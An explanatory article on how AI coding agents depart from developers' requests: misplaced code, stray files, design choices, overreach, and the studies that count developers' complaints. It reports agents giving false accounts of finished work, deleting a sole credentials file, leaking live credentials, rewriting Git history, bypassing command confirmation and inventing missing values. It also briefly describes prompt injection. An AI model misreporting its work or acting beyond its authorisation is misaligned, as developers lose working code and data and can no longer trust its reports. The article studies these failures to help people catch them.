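# Misplaced code, unwanted files and unwanted design choices in AI coding agents

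## What a coding agent does and how it can depart from a request

An AI coding agent is a language model that works on a software project by itself, in a loop of reading files, editing them and running commands. Older AI tools for programmers completed a line of code or answered a question in a chat window, and the programmer did the rest. Well-known examples of coding agents are Claude Code from Anthropic, Codex CLI from OpenAI, Gemini CLI from Google, and Cursor, a code editor with an agent inside it.

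Besides broken code, developers who use these agents complain that an agent may finish a task but put the new code in the wrong part of the project, add files nobody asked for, or make a design choice the developer would have rejected. These problems depend a good deal on what text reaches the model and what makes the agent stop.

### The agent loop

The model produces only text. A second program, the harness, opens files and runs tests for it, supplies its standing instructions, and applies whatever permissions the developer has set. Raschka's *Components of A Coding Agent* describes the harness as the software around the model that manages context, tools, prompts, state and control flow. Some research papers call it the framework or the scaffold. Strictly speaking, Claude Code and Codex CLI are harnesses, but most people use the names for the harness and model together.

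*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the cycle in OpenAI's Codex. The harness first assembles a prompt, which is all the text the model will receive. It contains descriptions of the available tools, rules on which folders the agent may write to and when it must ask, any standing instructions from the user, the current folder, and finally the developer's request. The model then replies with either a message to the developer or a tool call, which is a request for the harness to carry out one action, such as listing the files in a folder. After a tool call, the harness performs the action, appends the output to the prompt and sends the longer prompt back to the model. The cycle repeats until the model produces a message with no tool call.

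Other products work in much the same way. *Don't Blame the Large Language Model* (2026) finds the same core loop in all five harnesses it compares, although the number of tools ranges from 4 in OpenHands CLI's default set-up to 34 in Gemini CLI.

A worked example in Anthropic's *Agent loop* shows the cycle at the scale of a small repair. The developer types "Fix the failing tests in auth.ts". The model asks for the test command, the harness runs it, and three failures come back. The model asks to read `auth.ts` and its test file. Having received their contents, it asks for an edit to `auth.ts` and a second test run, and this time all three tests pass. Its next reply contains only text, to the effect that the bug is gone and the tests pass, and the loop ends. (Anthropic counts four turns here. Bolin would count one, since he uses "turn" for everything between a user's message and the agent's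 closing reply. Anyone comparing figures per turn should check which sense applies.)

Nothing in the basic cycle compares the result with what the developer had in mind. The loop stops when the model produces a message without a tool call. As Bolin points out, that message may be a question to the user, so the model can always ask before it guesses, but the loop does not require it to. According to Anthropic's guide to good practice with Claude Code, the agent "stops when the work looks done", and unless it has a check it can run, the developer has to notice every mistake. In the `auth.ts` example, the test suite was such a check, but only for the behaviour that the tests covered.

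The closing message may also be inaccurate, because the model generates it in the same way as everything else. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) analysed 20,574 real sessions in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*. In one session, a developer asked the agent to confirm, item by item, that a feature was complete and working. The agent answered that all ten tasks were in place, but when the developer tried to add an IP address, they got an error because the database lacked the necessary column.

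The model can also take in only a limited amount of text at once, known as its context window. Every file the agent reads and every command output uses up some of this space. When the window is nearly full, the harness replaces the older part of the conversation with a summary, and Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* warns that detailed instructions from early in the conversation may be lost. A restriction that the developer typed at the start of a long session may therefore be missing from the text the model works from when it makes its next edit.

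### The project around the agent

A repository is a project's files and their recorded history, usually kept with the program Git. The working directory is the folder in which a command runs and from which relative file paths start. It determines which file a path like `src/cart.ts` refers to, since a project with several sub-projects may have several files that match. Codex includes the working directory in the prompt, and its tool for running commands also has a field for it.

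Claude Code can access the files in the folder where the developer starts it and in all its subfolders, and other files with permission. It can also run any command the developer could run. Anthropic contrasts this with assistants that see only the file open in the editor. The wider access lets an agent fix a bug that spans several files, but it also gives the agent many places to put new code, most of which will be wrong.

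The developer sees the outcome as a diff, the list of lines and files that a change adds, removes or alters. In a team, the diff is usually part of a pull request, which GitHub's *About pull requests* defines as a proposal to merge a set of changes from one branch (a separate line of work in the repository) into another. Colleagues can read and discuss the proposal before the change enters the main code. GitHub shows the diff and the automated test results on separate tabs, and a reviewer can reasonably reject a change that passes every test.

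An instruction file, such as `CLAUDE.md` for Claude Code or `AGENTS.md` for several other agents, is a text file of standing project rules that the harness adds to the model's prompt. It usually includes the command that runs the tests, the house style, and where different kinds of code belong. Anthropic calls these instructions advisory, in contrast to scripts that the harness runs every time.

Developers use coding agents in either an IDE or a CLI. An IDE (integrated development environment) is an editor with built-in tools for running and debugging code. Cursor and GitHub Copilot work there, and the developer tends to watch edits arrive and respond in small steps. A CLI (command-line interface) is a text window for typing commands. Claude Code and Codex CLI began there, and developers more often use them to hand over a larger job, which may include committing code, deploying it or calling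 outside services. The underlying loop can be the same in both settings. Bolin writes that one harness drives Codex on the command line, in the cloud and in the editor VS Code. Tang and colleagues find different failures in the two settings, but they caution that the agents and tasks also differ, so the interface may not be the cause.

### What the developer said and what the developer wanted

*Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (Gabriel, 2020) distinguishes several things an AI system might align with, including instructions and expressed intentions. A system aligned with instructions does what the person tells it to do, while one aligned with expressed intentions does what the person means it to do. Gabriel illustrates the difference with King Midas, who asked that everything he touched turn to gold and got exactly that. He argues that closing this "instruction-intention gap"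 may require a fairly complete grasp of the language, institutions and practices that give words their implied meaning.

In a software project, much of that implied meaning is specific to the project. An experienced colleague knows that the team abandoned a library last year and that nobody edits the generated files by hand, but the request may mention neither. A request that leaves out something the agent needs to know is underspecified, and nearly all short requests are underspecified to some degree. The agent has to guess what is missing, and a guess that suits most projects may be wrong for this one.

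A developer's intention may still be incomplete when they make a request. Tang and colleagues note that developers rarely provide a full specification at the outset and often change direction once they see what the agent has produced. Some apparent failures to infer what a developer wanted therefore occur because the developer had not yet decided.

### Four ways to depart from a request

The simplest way an agent can depart from a request is by writing code that does not work. Tang and colleagues call this a faulty implementation when the agent attempted the right task, within the right bounds, but got the code wrong. In one session, a developer wanted more thorough tests for a function that normalises years, and the agent added a test that expected 1961 where the function returned 1936. The next test run exposed the mistake.

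Code in the wrong place or form is harder to catch than broken code because it still runs. The closest category in the same study is misread intent, where the agent misinterprets an ambiguous request. In one case, a developer asked whether a page could be paginated. The agent built infinite scroll and called it pagination, and the developer then asked how to get to the next page.

A constraint violation, the most common of the four in these sessions, occurs when the agent breaks a rule that the developer stated explicitly. One developer wanted a minimal database change, to allow empty values in one column, but the agent produced a full migration workflow. Whether a departure counts as a constraint violation or as misread intent can depend entirely on what the developer had written down. Putting code in the wrong folder, for example, is misread intent unless the instruction file has a rule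 about folders.

Overreach is an action or change beyond the scope of the request, where scope means everything the request authorises, whether stated or plainly implied. Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Overeager Coding Agents*, give it a formal definition. In slightly simplified notation, an action *op* is overeager when

*op* ∉ *A* and (*W*(*op*) ≠ ∅ or *R*(*op*) ∩ *S* ≠ ∅)

Here *A* is the set of actions that the request explicitly or implicitly authorises, *W*(*op*) is whatever the action changes on the machine, *R*(*op*) is whatever it reads, and *S* is a predefined list of sensitive places, such as the folder holding a user's login keys. An agent overreaches if it writes an extra file that *A* does not cover, but not if it opens an ordinary source file that turns out to be irrelevant.

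Their leading example is a casual request to tidy a folder of five files. Two are rubbish, two belong to the project, and the fifth, `.env.old`, is the only copy of the passwords for the live system. The request authorised deleting only the two rubbish files, but three of the four agents they show also deleted the passwords. *SNARE* (2026) similarly reports that all four pairings of agent and model leaked live credentials while carrying out a request to move an old database to a new layout.

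The weak point of the definition is *A*. Qu and colleagues write it down for each of their test scenarios, but they note that users rarely list what is off limits. Most teams would say that "add a discount field" authorises a new test for the field. Whether it authorises a new page of documentation is less clear, and two developers on the same team might disagree.

The cases are hard to separate in practice. When a developer asked why the second slide of a presentation was in landscape, the agent took the question as a complaint and changed the document's format. Tang and colleagues label this as both overreach and misread intent. Their main example of a constraint violation is an agent whose configuration changes destroyed a store of user accounts. Their codebook requires the constraint to be literally stated, but their own summary of the episode says the agent should have inferred it. Two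 researchers who labelled 100 episodes by hand chose exactly the same set of symptoms in 79% of them.

The distinctions are still useful because developers have to look for each problem in a different place. Running the program will show faulty code. Someone has to compare the diff with the written rule to spot a constraint violation. Overreach may appear only in the record of commands, since a file deleted outside the repository doesn't appear in the diff. Finding working code in the wrong place often takes a person who knows the project.

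Prompt injection is a different problem, which an engineering post by Anthropic describes as instructions planted in a file, web page or tool output that turn the agent from the user's task to an attacker's. This is possible because the agent's loop puts whatever a tool returns into the prompt. Deliberate misuse is also different, because the user wants the harmful result and an agent that delivers it has done what the user both asked for and intended. Qu and colleagues set both problems aside by studying only benign requests, which have no hostile purpose and which an agent can complete without leaving their scope. However, one of the scenario types in their seed pool is called prompt-injection compliance, so the separation is not perfect.

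### An invented example: limiting failed logins

The following project is invented. A small web shop keeps its code in three folders:

- `src/api` holds the request handlers, which receive a request from a customer's browser and send back an answer.
- `src/services` holds the business rules, such as when a customer may return an order or when an account is locked.
- `src/lib` holds shared helpers, among them a rate limiter, which counts how often something happens within a given time and refuses once the count passes a limit.

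The developer types only "limit failed logins". She wants a rule about accounts, placed in `src/services`, that uses the existing rate limiter, and one line in the login handler that calls the rule. She mentions none of this in her request, nor does she specify how many attempts to allow, over what period, or whether to count them by account or by network address.

Suppose the agent allows five attempts, and she is happy with that number. The tests check that the system refuses a sixth attempt after five wrong passwords, and that a customer with the right password can still log in. Each of the following results passes these tests.

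| Result | What the agent delivers | What the developer objects to |
|---|---|---|
| Misplaced | The whole rule sits inside the login handler in `src/api` | The mobile app logs in through another handler and has no limit |
| Cluttered | The rule is in `src/services`, but the diff also contains a summary document, a demo script and a leftover log file | She has to read and delete three files before she can merge the change |
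| Badly designed | The rule is in `src/services` and uses a second rate limiter, newly written | The shop now has two limiters to maintain, and a fix to one will miss the other |

The tests pass because they call the login code and compare its output with the expected output. They do not check which folder the code is in, what else the agent added, or whether the project already had a limiter. A test for the mobile app's login would have caught the first result, but nobody had written one. No ordinary test of behaviour would catch the other two.

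Small changes to the example would put it in a different category. If the shop's `CLAUDE.md` said "business rules belong in `src/services`", the misplaced version would be a constraint violation, even though the diff would be the same. If the agent had also raised the minimum password length, reasoning that this would make logins safer too, that would be overreach. And if the counter never reset after a successful login, so that regular customers locked themselves out over the course of a year, the code would be faulty.

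## How often developers have to correct their agents

A developer who receives one of the three unwanted versions in the shop example can complain to the agent or silently fix the code herself. Complaints appear in the chat log, and researchers have counted them in two large collections of real sessions. Silent fixes are much harder to count. The more detailed of the two studies, by Tang and colleagues, covers 20,574 sessions in 1,639 repositories.

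### Where the sessions come from

Tang and colleagues used two sources, both limited to sessions that developers chose to publish. One is SpecStory, a tool that saves each chat with an agent as a text file inside the project. If the developer puts the project on GitHub, anyone can read the chat. *Programming by Chat* (2026), by several of the same researchers, describes finding these files by searching GitHub for the folder where SpecStory stores them. The researchers removed many duplicates, because some developers had copied their chat histories as backups, and one person accounted for 58% of the copies. After this and further filtering, they had 11,579 sessions by 899 developers.

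The second source, *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026), is a dataset of sessions from public repositories whose developers had installed a logging tool made by Entire.io. The tool records the developer's prompts and the agent's replies and tool calls, and links them to the code the developer eventually commits. Tang and colleagues took part of their CLI sessions from this dataset, so the two studies are not fully independent.

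### From chat logs to counted episodes

Nobody could read 20,574 sessions by hand, so Tang and colleagues gave the job to GPT-5.4, a language model from OpenAI, in three stages.

First, the model read each session and wrote a short record of every breakdown the developer had to correct. It was instructed to record an episode only if the developer visibly objected, to support each record with a quotation, and to leave out doubtful cases. This produced 29,896 candidate episodes.

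In the second stage, the model compared each candidate with its quotations and discarded those that the quotations did not support, leaving 16,118. About 36% of the discarded records described the agent as failing to do something that it may well have done, since many tools leave commands and file edits out of the chat transcript. Another 39% described a fault that the developer had never complained about. When the researchers loosened this filter and read 30 of the additional records it let through, 27 were false alarms.

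Finally, the model labelled each remaining episode with what went wrong, why, what damage followed and whether anyone fixed it. Two researchers labelled 100 episodes and settled their disagreements, and the model's labels matched theirs 82% of the time on average. Human reviewers judged about 93% of the extracted episodes they checked to be genuine. The researchers also ran all three stages on 500 sessions with a second model, Claude Opus 4.8, which found 362 episodes, compared with 340 for GPT-5.4.

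The count is therefore fairly reliable for what it covers, which is complaints that a developer typed into the chat.

### What went wrong

The table gives each of the seven symptoms as a share of all 16,118 episodes and as a share of the episodes in each setting. The columns add up to more than 100% because about 30% of episodes have more than one label.

| Symptom | What the agent did | All | IDE | CLI |
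|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constraint violation | Broke a rule the developer had stated | 38.33% | 32.26% | 49.49% |
| Misread intent | Acted on a wrong reading of the request | 26.95% | 28.39% | 24.31% |
| Inaccurate self-reporting | Gave a false account of its own work | 22.58% | 20.36% | 26.66% |
| Faulty implementation | Wrote incorrect code for the right task | 17.82% | 22.89% | 8.49% |
| Wrong project diagnosis | Misunderstood the code or the cause of a problem | 11.56% | 12.78% | 9.30% |
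| Overreach | Acted beyond the scope of the request | 10.20% | 11.50% | 7.80% |
| Operational error | Issued a malformed command or tool call | 2.87% | 2.09% | 4.32% |

The first row shows that 38% of the episodes in which a developer complained involved a broken rule. Nobody counted the rules that agents obeyed, so this figure is not the share of all rules that agents broke.

Many of these broken rules concern how the agent works with the developer. Agents kept asking for confirmation after the developer had told them not to, or marked tasks as done without the approval the developer had required. When agents overreached, they commonly treated a question as permission to change the code, or a narrow task as permission to add infrastructure or alter the architecture.

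Misplaced code, unwanted files and unwanted design choices can fall under constraint violation, misread intent or overreach, but none of the seven rows is specific to them. Those three categories account for a large part of the complaints, but the study doesn't show how many were about a misplaced file.

Tang and colleagues report 0.132 episodes per user turn in IDE sessions and 0.051 in CLI sessions, or about one for every eight developer messages in an editor and one for every twenty on the command line. The rate per turn fell over the period they studied. Episodes also cluster within repositories. If one session contained an episode, the next session in that repository contained one 51.9% of the time, compared with 33.6% otherwise. This may be because some projects are harder for agents, or because some developers complain more.

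### What the causes can and cannot explain

The most common cause, at 36.49% of episodes, is what Tang and colleagues call instruction-following failure. This is a leftover category for cases where the instruction was clear, the agent did not follow it, and the log shows no more specific reason. It accounts for 73.68% of the constraint violations but explains little about why agents broke the rules. In another 26.85% of episodes, the model could not determine any cause.

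The smaller categories are more informative:

- In 15.36% of episodes the developer's instruction left something out or was ambiguous. Among cases of misread intent this rises to 44.10%.
- In 11.11% the agent acted before it had looked at enough of the project. This is the most common cause of a wrong diagnosis. In one session the agent blamed a failed build on old settings and told the developer that the files named in the error did not exist. They did.
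- In 9.47% the agent understood the request and chose to do more.
- In 4.30% the agent lost track of something established earlier in the conversation, such as a visual style the developer had already chosen.
- In 2.44% the agent's usual habits overrode a stated preference. One developer asked for a minimal script and got extra checks on data that had already passed validation.

The figures for causes are less reliable than those for symptoms. The two researchers agreed on the cause in only 65% of the episodes they labelled, and the model matched their final answer in 72%. Still, unclear requests could explain most of the complaints only if the figure for ambiguous instructions were far too low. Judging by the log, the typical developer in this sample had said what they wanted.

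### Editor and command line

In the last two columns of the table, constraint violations make up nearly half of CLI episodes and less than a third of IDE episodes. This could mean that agents on the command line are worse at obeying rules.

But CLI sessions have far fewer episodes per turn. Multiplying the rates by the shares gives roughly 4.3 constraint violations per 100 user turns in the IDE and 2.5 in the CLI, though the rates may be averages over sessions, which would make these figures inexact. Constraint violations make up a larger share of CLI complaints because other complaints, especially about faulty code, drop even more. A CLI turn also tends to cover a bigger job. Neither figure is enough to conclude that one interface is safer.

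Among the harmful episodes, the damage was limited to the code or task at hand in 83.67% of IDE cases, compared with 58.85% of CLI cases. CLI agents more often affected the rest of the project (31.03% against 12.70%), for example by committing work to the wrong branch, or something outside it (7.82% against 1.60%), such as a live website. Tang and colleagues attribute this to the wider range of jobs developers give CLI agents.

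Since the CLI sessions came from two sources and the IDE sessions from one, the researchers repeated the comparison using SpecStory alone. The differences shrank but kept the same direction, with constraint violations at 44.75% of CLI episodes and 32.26% of IDE episodes. The source of the logs therefore can't be the whole explanation, but differences in agents and tasks still could be.

### What the episodes cost

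In 90.50% of the 16,118 episodes, the developer lost only effort and trust. A further 8.44% caused damage that was easy to reverse, such as a broken build. Only 11 episodes, or 0.07%, caused damage that was hard to reverse. For example, agents finalised a release without confirmation, or rewrote a repository's Git history and deleted the developer's uncommitted work.

The 90.50% figure is less precise than its two decimal places suggest, because the model's severity labels matched the researchers' in only 64% of the cases they checked, the lowest accuracy of any label. The boundary between lost effort and minor damage is especially unclear, and working code that nobody wanted can evidently get either label. The model labeled the infinite-scroll episode as lost effort and trust only, although the codebook reserves that label for output that never reached the project. It labeled the reformatted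 presentation as damage.

Only 1,504 episodes (9.33%) have a resolution visible in the log. In the rest, the developer may have fixed the problem outside the chat, or the agent may have fixed it and the developer moved on without saying so. Of the 1,504 visible resolutions, 91.49% came after the developer pushed back. The developer took over in 5.52%, and the agent corrected itself in 2.99%.

The 91.49% figure applies to about 1,376 episodes, or 8.5% of the total, so it is wrong to say that 91% of agent failures need a human to correct them. The figure is also high partly because the study includes an episode only if the developer objected. Mistakes that agents noticed and fixed before anyone complained are usually missing, so the data don't give a good estimate of how often agents catch their own errors.

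### What developers fix without complaining

Suppose the shop's developer receives the cluttered version of the login limit, deletes the three extra files and merges the rest. Tang and colleagues would not count this case, because she typed no complaint. They would also miss the misplaced version if she didn't notice it until a customer found the hole in the mobile app three months later.

In about 15% of the candidates their filter discarded, or roughly 2,060 records, an agent was criticised for doing something unrequested, but the quotations contained no objection from the developer. That is more than the roughly 1,640 episodes of overreach in the final count. Some of those developers were probably glad of the extra work and others may have deleted it without comment, but the logs don't show which.

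Tang and colleagues think they captured overreach more completely than small coding errors, because overreach tends to provoke complaints, while developers often fix small errors in the editor without comment. This seems right for an agent that deploys a website unasked, but less convincing for a stray file, which is easier to delete than to complain about. They also observe that developers took over from the agent more often after overreach than after any other symptom, probably because clicking "undo" is easier than describing what to roll back. The 10.20% for overreach is best read as a share of complaints, which excludes an unknown number of cases that developers fixed without comment.

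The sample is also unusual because these developers adopted new logging tools early and were willing to publish their conversations. It includes little private company code, where house rules may be stricter and reviewers less forgiving.

### Interruptions and pushback in SWE-chat

Baumann and colleagues measured corrections more broadly. The September 2026 edition of their dataset holds almost 18,000 sessions from 707 repositories, but their figures on corrections cover only Claude Code sessions. Users interrupted the agent in 4.5% of turns, and in another 45.7% they pushed back after it had finished. Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification in only about 3% of turns.

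Pushback here means a correction, a rejection or a failure report. In a correction, the user redirects the agent or supplies something it missed. In a rejection, the user tells the agent to undo its work, which may be working code that the user did not want. In a failure report, the user tells the agent that the result is broken.

A pushback rate of 46% is about nine times the episode rate that Tang and colleagues found in CLI sessions, even though some of the sessions come from the same dataset. Most of the gap probably comes from their different definitions. Baumann and colleagues count any prompt that corrects or redirects the agent, even when the user has changed their mind ("on second thought, skip the tests"). Tang and colleagues count an episode only if it materially held the developer up, and several complaints about the same mistake can count as one episode.

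The 46% also depends on labels from a small language model, Qwen3.5-9B, which read each prompt with the conversation before it. When Baumann and colleagues tested it on 100 prompts that people had labelled, it correctly distinguished pushback from ordinary prompts in 79 cases. Two people doing the same task agreed on 94% of prompts. A larger model got 83 right but cost too much to run on every prompt. With that many errors, the true share could be several points higher or lower, and the researchers warn against accepting language models' labels without checking them.

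Most of the pushback does not seem to come from users changing their minds. In the April edition, users who reversed their overall goal accounted for 5% to 10% of sessions, depending on how much of the code the agent wrote. The most common type of user kept the same goal and corrected how the agent carried it out. A language model assigned these types too, and it was right about 69% of the time. Such corrections fit the complaint that an agent does the right task in the wrong way, but they also fit ordinary iteration, in which a developer sees a first version and asks for adjustments. In the same edition, 90% of sessions scored at least 50 out of 100 for overall success, so a correction rarely meant that the session had failed.

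Pushback varied with the type of work, reaching 74% of prompts in a group about the visible parts of user interfaces, where users can see at once that a result is not what they pictured. In 14.7% of the turns that users interrupted, the agent's last tool call was the one Claude Code uses to finish planning and start work, although this call makes up only 0.1% of all tool calls. Many users evidently read the plan, disliked it and stopped the agent before it changed any code.

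### How much of the agent's code survives

SWE-chat can also detect some silent corrections, because Baumann and colleagues compare what the agent wrote with what the developer committed. They replay the agent's file edits in order, mark every line it introduced and check which of those lines are in the commit. They then calculate two ratios:

coding efficiency = agent lines in the commit ÷ all lines the agent produced

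code survival rate = agent lines in the commit ÷ agent lines left when the agent finished

Suppose an agent writes 100 lines and then rewrites 20 of them. It has produced 120 lines, of which 100 are left. If the developer commits 60 of those, the coding efficiency is 50% (60 of 120) and the survival rate is 60% (60 of 100). Coding efficiency counts the lines the agent itself replaced as waste, while the survival rate measures only how much of the remaining code the developer committed.

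Coding efficiency was 59.4% in the September edition, so about four in ten lines that agents produced never reached a commit. In April it was 44.3%, mostly because developers deleted 42.2% of the code that agents had produced. Agents rewriting their own work accounted for much less of the loss.

The rise in efficiency from 44.3% to 59.4% may be partly due to better agents, but the sample also changed. Claude Code's share of sessions fell from 85% to 68.8%. Sessions in which the agent wrote at least 99% of the committed code, which Baumann and colleagues call vibe coding, grew from under 20% in February to over 50% in recent months. In April, their efficiency was 59.0%, compared with 38.2% for sessions in which the developer and agent wrote the code together. A growing share of vibe coding would therefore raise the average even if no agent improved. The researchers add that developers may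 keep more code in vibe coding sessions because they check it less carefully.

Both ratios cover only the 47.7% of sessions whose lines the researchers could unambiguously match to a commit. They also leave out sessions whose output the developer abandoned entirely, because those logs never reach the public repository. This omission probably makes agents look more efficient than they are.

These measures handle misplaced code poorly. If the shop's developer merges the login rule while it is still in the wrong folder, every line counts as surviving. If she notices and moves the rule to `src/services`, the same lines may count as deleted, because the method does not follow code that a person rewrites in another file. Counting moved code as deleted seems to be uncommon. Baumann and colleagues examined 100 deletions by hand and found that in 92, the code did not reappear in the commit in any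 form.

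## Code and files put in the wrong place

Complaints in chat logs and counts of surviving lines provide little information about misplaced code. The term covers two failures with different causes. The agent may use the wrong path and put the file in the root folder, in another copy of the project or in a folder that did not exist before. It may also use a valid path but put the code in the wrong module or layer, like the login limit inside a request handler in the invented shop. A developer can often prevent wrong paths by changing the set-up, while putting code in the right module or layer depends more on what the agent knew about the project when it wrote the code.

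### How a path leads to a file

Unlike a relative path such as `src/cart.ts`, an absolute path, such as `/home/ana/work/shop/src/cart.ts`, starts at the top of the disk and identifies the same file from any folder. Writing to a relative path takes three steps:

1. The model composes the path from the text in its prompt, such as a folder listing or an earlier command output.
2. The harness, or a separate tool, joins the path to a base folder. This is usually the working directory, but it can also be the workspace root, which is the folder the developer opened in the editor.
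3. The tool writes the file. Some tools also create any folders that are missing.

Suppose the shop is in `~/work/shop`, next to several other projects in `~/work`, and the model tries to create `src/services/lockout.ts`. Where the file ends up depends on the base folder.

| Base folder | Where the file goes | Result |
|---|---|---|
| `~/work/shop` | `~/work/shop/src/services/lockout.ts` | Correct |
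| `~/work` | `~/work/src/services/lockout.ts` | A stray `src` folder outside every project |
| `~/work/shop/src` | `~/work/shop/src/src/services/lockout.ts` | A doubled folder inside the project |
| `~/copies/shop-2` | `~/copies/shop-2/src/services/lockout.ts` | The right folder in the wrong copy |

None of the three wrong results has to cause an error, because the computer accepts all four paths.

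A Cursor user described the second row in a 2025 forum post, *Sonnet having a real tough time figuring out how to put files*. They had opened a folder that held several repositories and no code of its own. The agent, running on Anthropic's Sonnet model, read the right file under `project-x/src/api` but often wrote the new version to `src/api` in the workspace root, creating a `src` folder there. The user then had two full copies of the file, and only the misplaced one contained the changes.

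The user suspected that the editing tool had a different working directory from the terminal, because rules that kept terminal commands in the right folder didn't affect edits. That would be a failure at step 2, but nobody in the thread confirmed it. The user never saw the problem with another model, Grok Code, so the model may also have contributed.

Other users have posted similar reports. In *AI Project Management and File Organization Issues*, the agent created a new project in a subfolder and then put later files in the root. In *Claude always runs commands from repo root instead of correct working directory*, Claude tried to start a mobile app from the repository root instead of from `apps/mobile`, and the command failed. A *Bug Report* on Google's developer forum describes the company's Antigravity agent reading and writing in the folders of unrelated projects. Each report is one user's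 account, so they show that the failure happens but not how often.

The base folder can also change during a session. According to one agent product's help page, *Working Directory*, its tools resolve relative paths at each call, while earlier tool results stay in the conversation unchanged. If the developer switches folders halfway through, `src/cart.ts` may refer to one file in an old result and a different file in a new call.

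Absolute paths avoid the ambiguity in step 2, but the model still has to write them, and they will be wrong if it is wrong about where the project is. They can also point outside the project. Docker warns that its agent's file tools are unrestricted by default, so an absolute path, or one that climbs through parent folders with `..`, can reach anything the agent's process can.

### Second copies of the project

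Many developers now run several agents at once and give each its own Git worktree. Anthropic describes a worktree as a separate working directory that has its own files and branch but shares the repository's history with the main copy. This lets one agent build a feature while another fixes a bug, but it also means that nearly every file exists at least twice under the same relative path.

In *Parallel agents writes to the root repository instead of the worktree*, a Cursor user reports that an agent edited the main copy of the repository although its instructions limited it to the worktree. When the user asked why, the agent quoted the instruction and admitted the mistake. The user concluded that the separation depended entirely on the model following its prompt. In another thread, *Multi-agent copy from worktree*, a reply on behalf of Cursor's team called this a known issue and added that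 the agent could also bypass the step where the user confirms a command. The reply suggested watching which directory the agent was working in and stopping it if it began copying into the main one.

A third user's *Bug Report* to Cursor describes the reverse mistake, in which a file meant for the main project ended up in a duplicate set of nested folders inside the worktree. According to the user, part of the path matched the folder structure above it, and Cursor then resolved the path from the wrong root.

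An agent's additional tools can write to the wrong copy of a project if they track its location separately. codescout, which gives agents extra tools for searching and editing code, runs as a separate process. When Claude Code enters a worktree, the terminal moves there but codescout does not. According to codescout's *Git Worktree Support*, its tools then keep writing to the main copy without any error, because the path is valid in both places. The fix is to switch codescout to the worktree immediately after Claude Code enters it.

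Tests may not catch this kind of mistake. If the agent edits the wrong copy and runs the tests there, they can all pass, and the agent's closing message will be accurate for that copy. The developer, who runs the program from the other copy, will still have the bug.

### A valid path in the wrong module

Most larger projects have rules about what each part of the code may do. *Theory of Code Space*, a 2026 benchmark of how well agents understand a project's architecture, includes three kinds of rule in its test projects. The first forbids one module from importing another directly, the second allows a module to reach another only through a particular interface, and the third requires data to be validated before it reaches a certain module.

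An agent can break such a rule because it hasn't read enough. If asked to limit failed logins, it will probably search the shop's code for "login" and find the handler in `src/api`. The password check is there, so if the agent opens only that file, it looks like a sensible place to count failures. The agent can't tell from that file that the mobile app has its own handler, or that `src/lib` already has a rate limiter.

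*ContextBench* (2026) measures how much of the necessary code agents find. It has 1,136 tasks from 66 repositories, each a real problem that someone had reported and fixed. For each task, experienced developers marked the code needed for the fix. The benchmark records what the agent opens and calculates two ratios:

recall = necessary code the agent opened ÷ all necessary code

precision = necessary code the agent opened ÷ all code the agent opened

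The table gives the averages for four models in the same simple harness, on 500 of the tasks.

| Model | File recall | File precision | Line recall | Line precision | Problems fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 72.0% | 66.5% | 58.8% | 37.4% | 53.0% |
| GPT-5 | 68.2% | 70.9% | 60.6% | 30.1% | 47.2% |
| Devstral 2 | 66.0% | 69.3% | 40.4% | 48.5% | 40.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 58.7% | 75.2% | 31.3% | 52.9% | 36.4% |

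Even the best of these models missed more than a quarter of the necessary files on average. More elaborate harnesses did not help much. With GPT-5, the highest file recall across the five harnesses was 73.3%, and the harness that achieved it opened far more irrelevant files. Agents also opened necessary code but failed to take it into account when they wrote the fix.

The models date from 2025 and the tasks were deliberately hard, so a current model on an ordinary task should do better. *ContextBench* shows that agents often start writing before reading all the relevant parts of the project, but it doesn't check where they put new code.

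Do, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR*, come closer to testing placement. In one task they moved a file into a folder of another repository, where it did not belong, and asked the agent to find and delete it. Some agents deleted the wrong file because they had not checked which files the rest of the code imported. In other tasks the agent had to move a function to another file, and some agents missed files that still referred to the old location.

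Across all the tasks that involved moving or deleting files, the share of runs with a reading error varied by harness and model, from 18.5% for Claude Code with Sonnet 4.5 to 67.5%. These rates include runs in which the agent read too much as well as too little, so the share that missed a necessary file is lower.

### What agents do when a fact is missing

Mohammadi, Klein and colleagues (2026), in *The Working Set of a Coding Agent*, call the facts an agent lacks at the moment of an edit its coherence debt. For an edit *e*, they define it as

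*D*(*e*) = |*C* ∖ (*R* ∪ *K*)|

where *C* is the set of facts the edit depends on, *R* is the facts in the agent's current context and *K* is the facts the model remembers from training. In the shop, the login limit depends on at least three facts: business rules belong in `src/services`, a rate limiter exists in `src/lib`, and the mobile app has its own handler. No model could remember these from training, so an agent that has read only the login handler has a debt of three.

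The researchers measured the effect of missing facts using tasks with eight independent parts. Each part needed a random value stored in a separate file, and four tests depended on that value. When they removed two, four, six or all eight values, the median number of tests passed fell from 32 to 24, 16, 8 and 0, a drop of four tests for each missing value.

The agents often carried on when a value they needed was missing, and some guessed it or left a placeholder. In one trial with all eight files gone, the agent created eight files, invented their contents and continued. When every necessary value was missing, Opus in Claude Code reported in all 8 trials that it could not proceed. In the same harness, Fable did so in 6 of 8 trials, Sonnet in 2 and Haiku in 1. GPT-5 in Codex CLI never did in 8 trials, nor did GLM-5.2 in 6 trials with a harness called opencode. The samples are small, but the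 gap between Opus and GPT-5 is very unlikely to be chance.

A developer might hope that an agent would pick up the project's habits from the existing code. Mohammadi and colleagues tested this with coding conventions, such as storing money as whole cents, which the existing code followed:

- With a written standard that agreed with the code, agents followed the better convention in 100% of decisions.
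- With no written standard, and only the code to learn from, they did so in 33%.
- With a written standard that demanded the worse practice, they did so in 0%.

In a related experiment, agents followed the standards document in all 39 trials when existing code contradicted it, even when the document prescribed the worse code. An outdated standard is therefore worse than none, and the researchers recommend deleting it.

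This seems to conflict with the complaints that Tang and colleagues collected, in which broken rules were the most common problem. But those complaints come from long, messy sessions and often concern how the agent works, such as whether it asks for approval, while Mohammadi and colleagues used short coding tasks with a handful of clear rules. None of the rules they describe was about folders, so it is a guess, though a reasonable one, that agents treat a rule like "business rules belong in `src/services`" the same way.

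The theory did less well on real projects. A score based on which related files the agent had recently read predicted success no better than chance on SWE-bench Verified, a set of problems from popular open-source repositories. One possible reason is that the models had been trained on these repositories. If so, the invented tasks are a better guide to a company's private code, which no public model should have been trained on.

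### When the request prescribes the architecture

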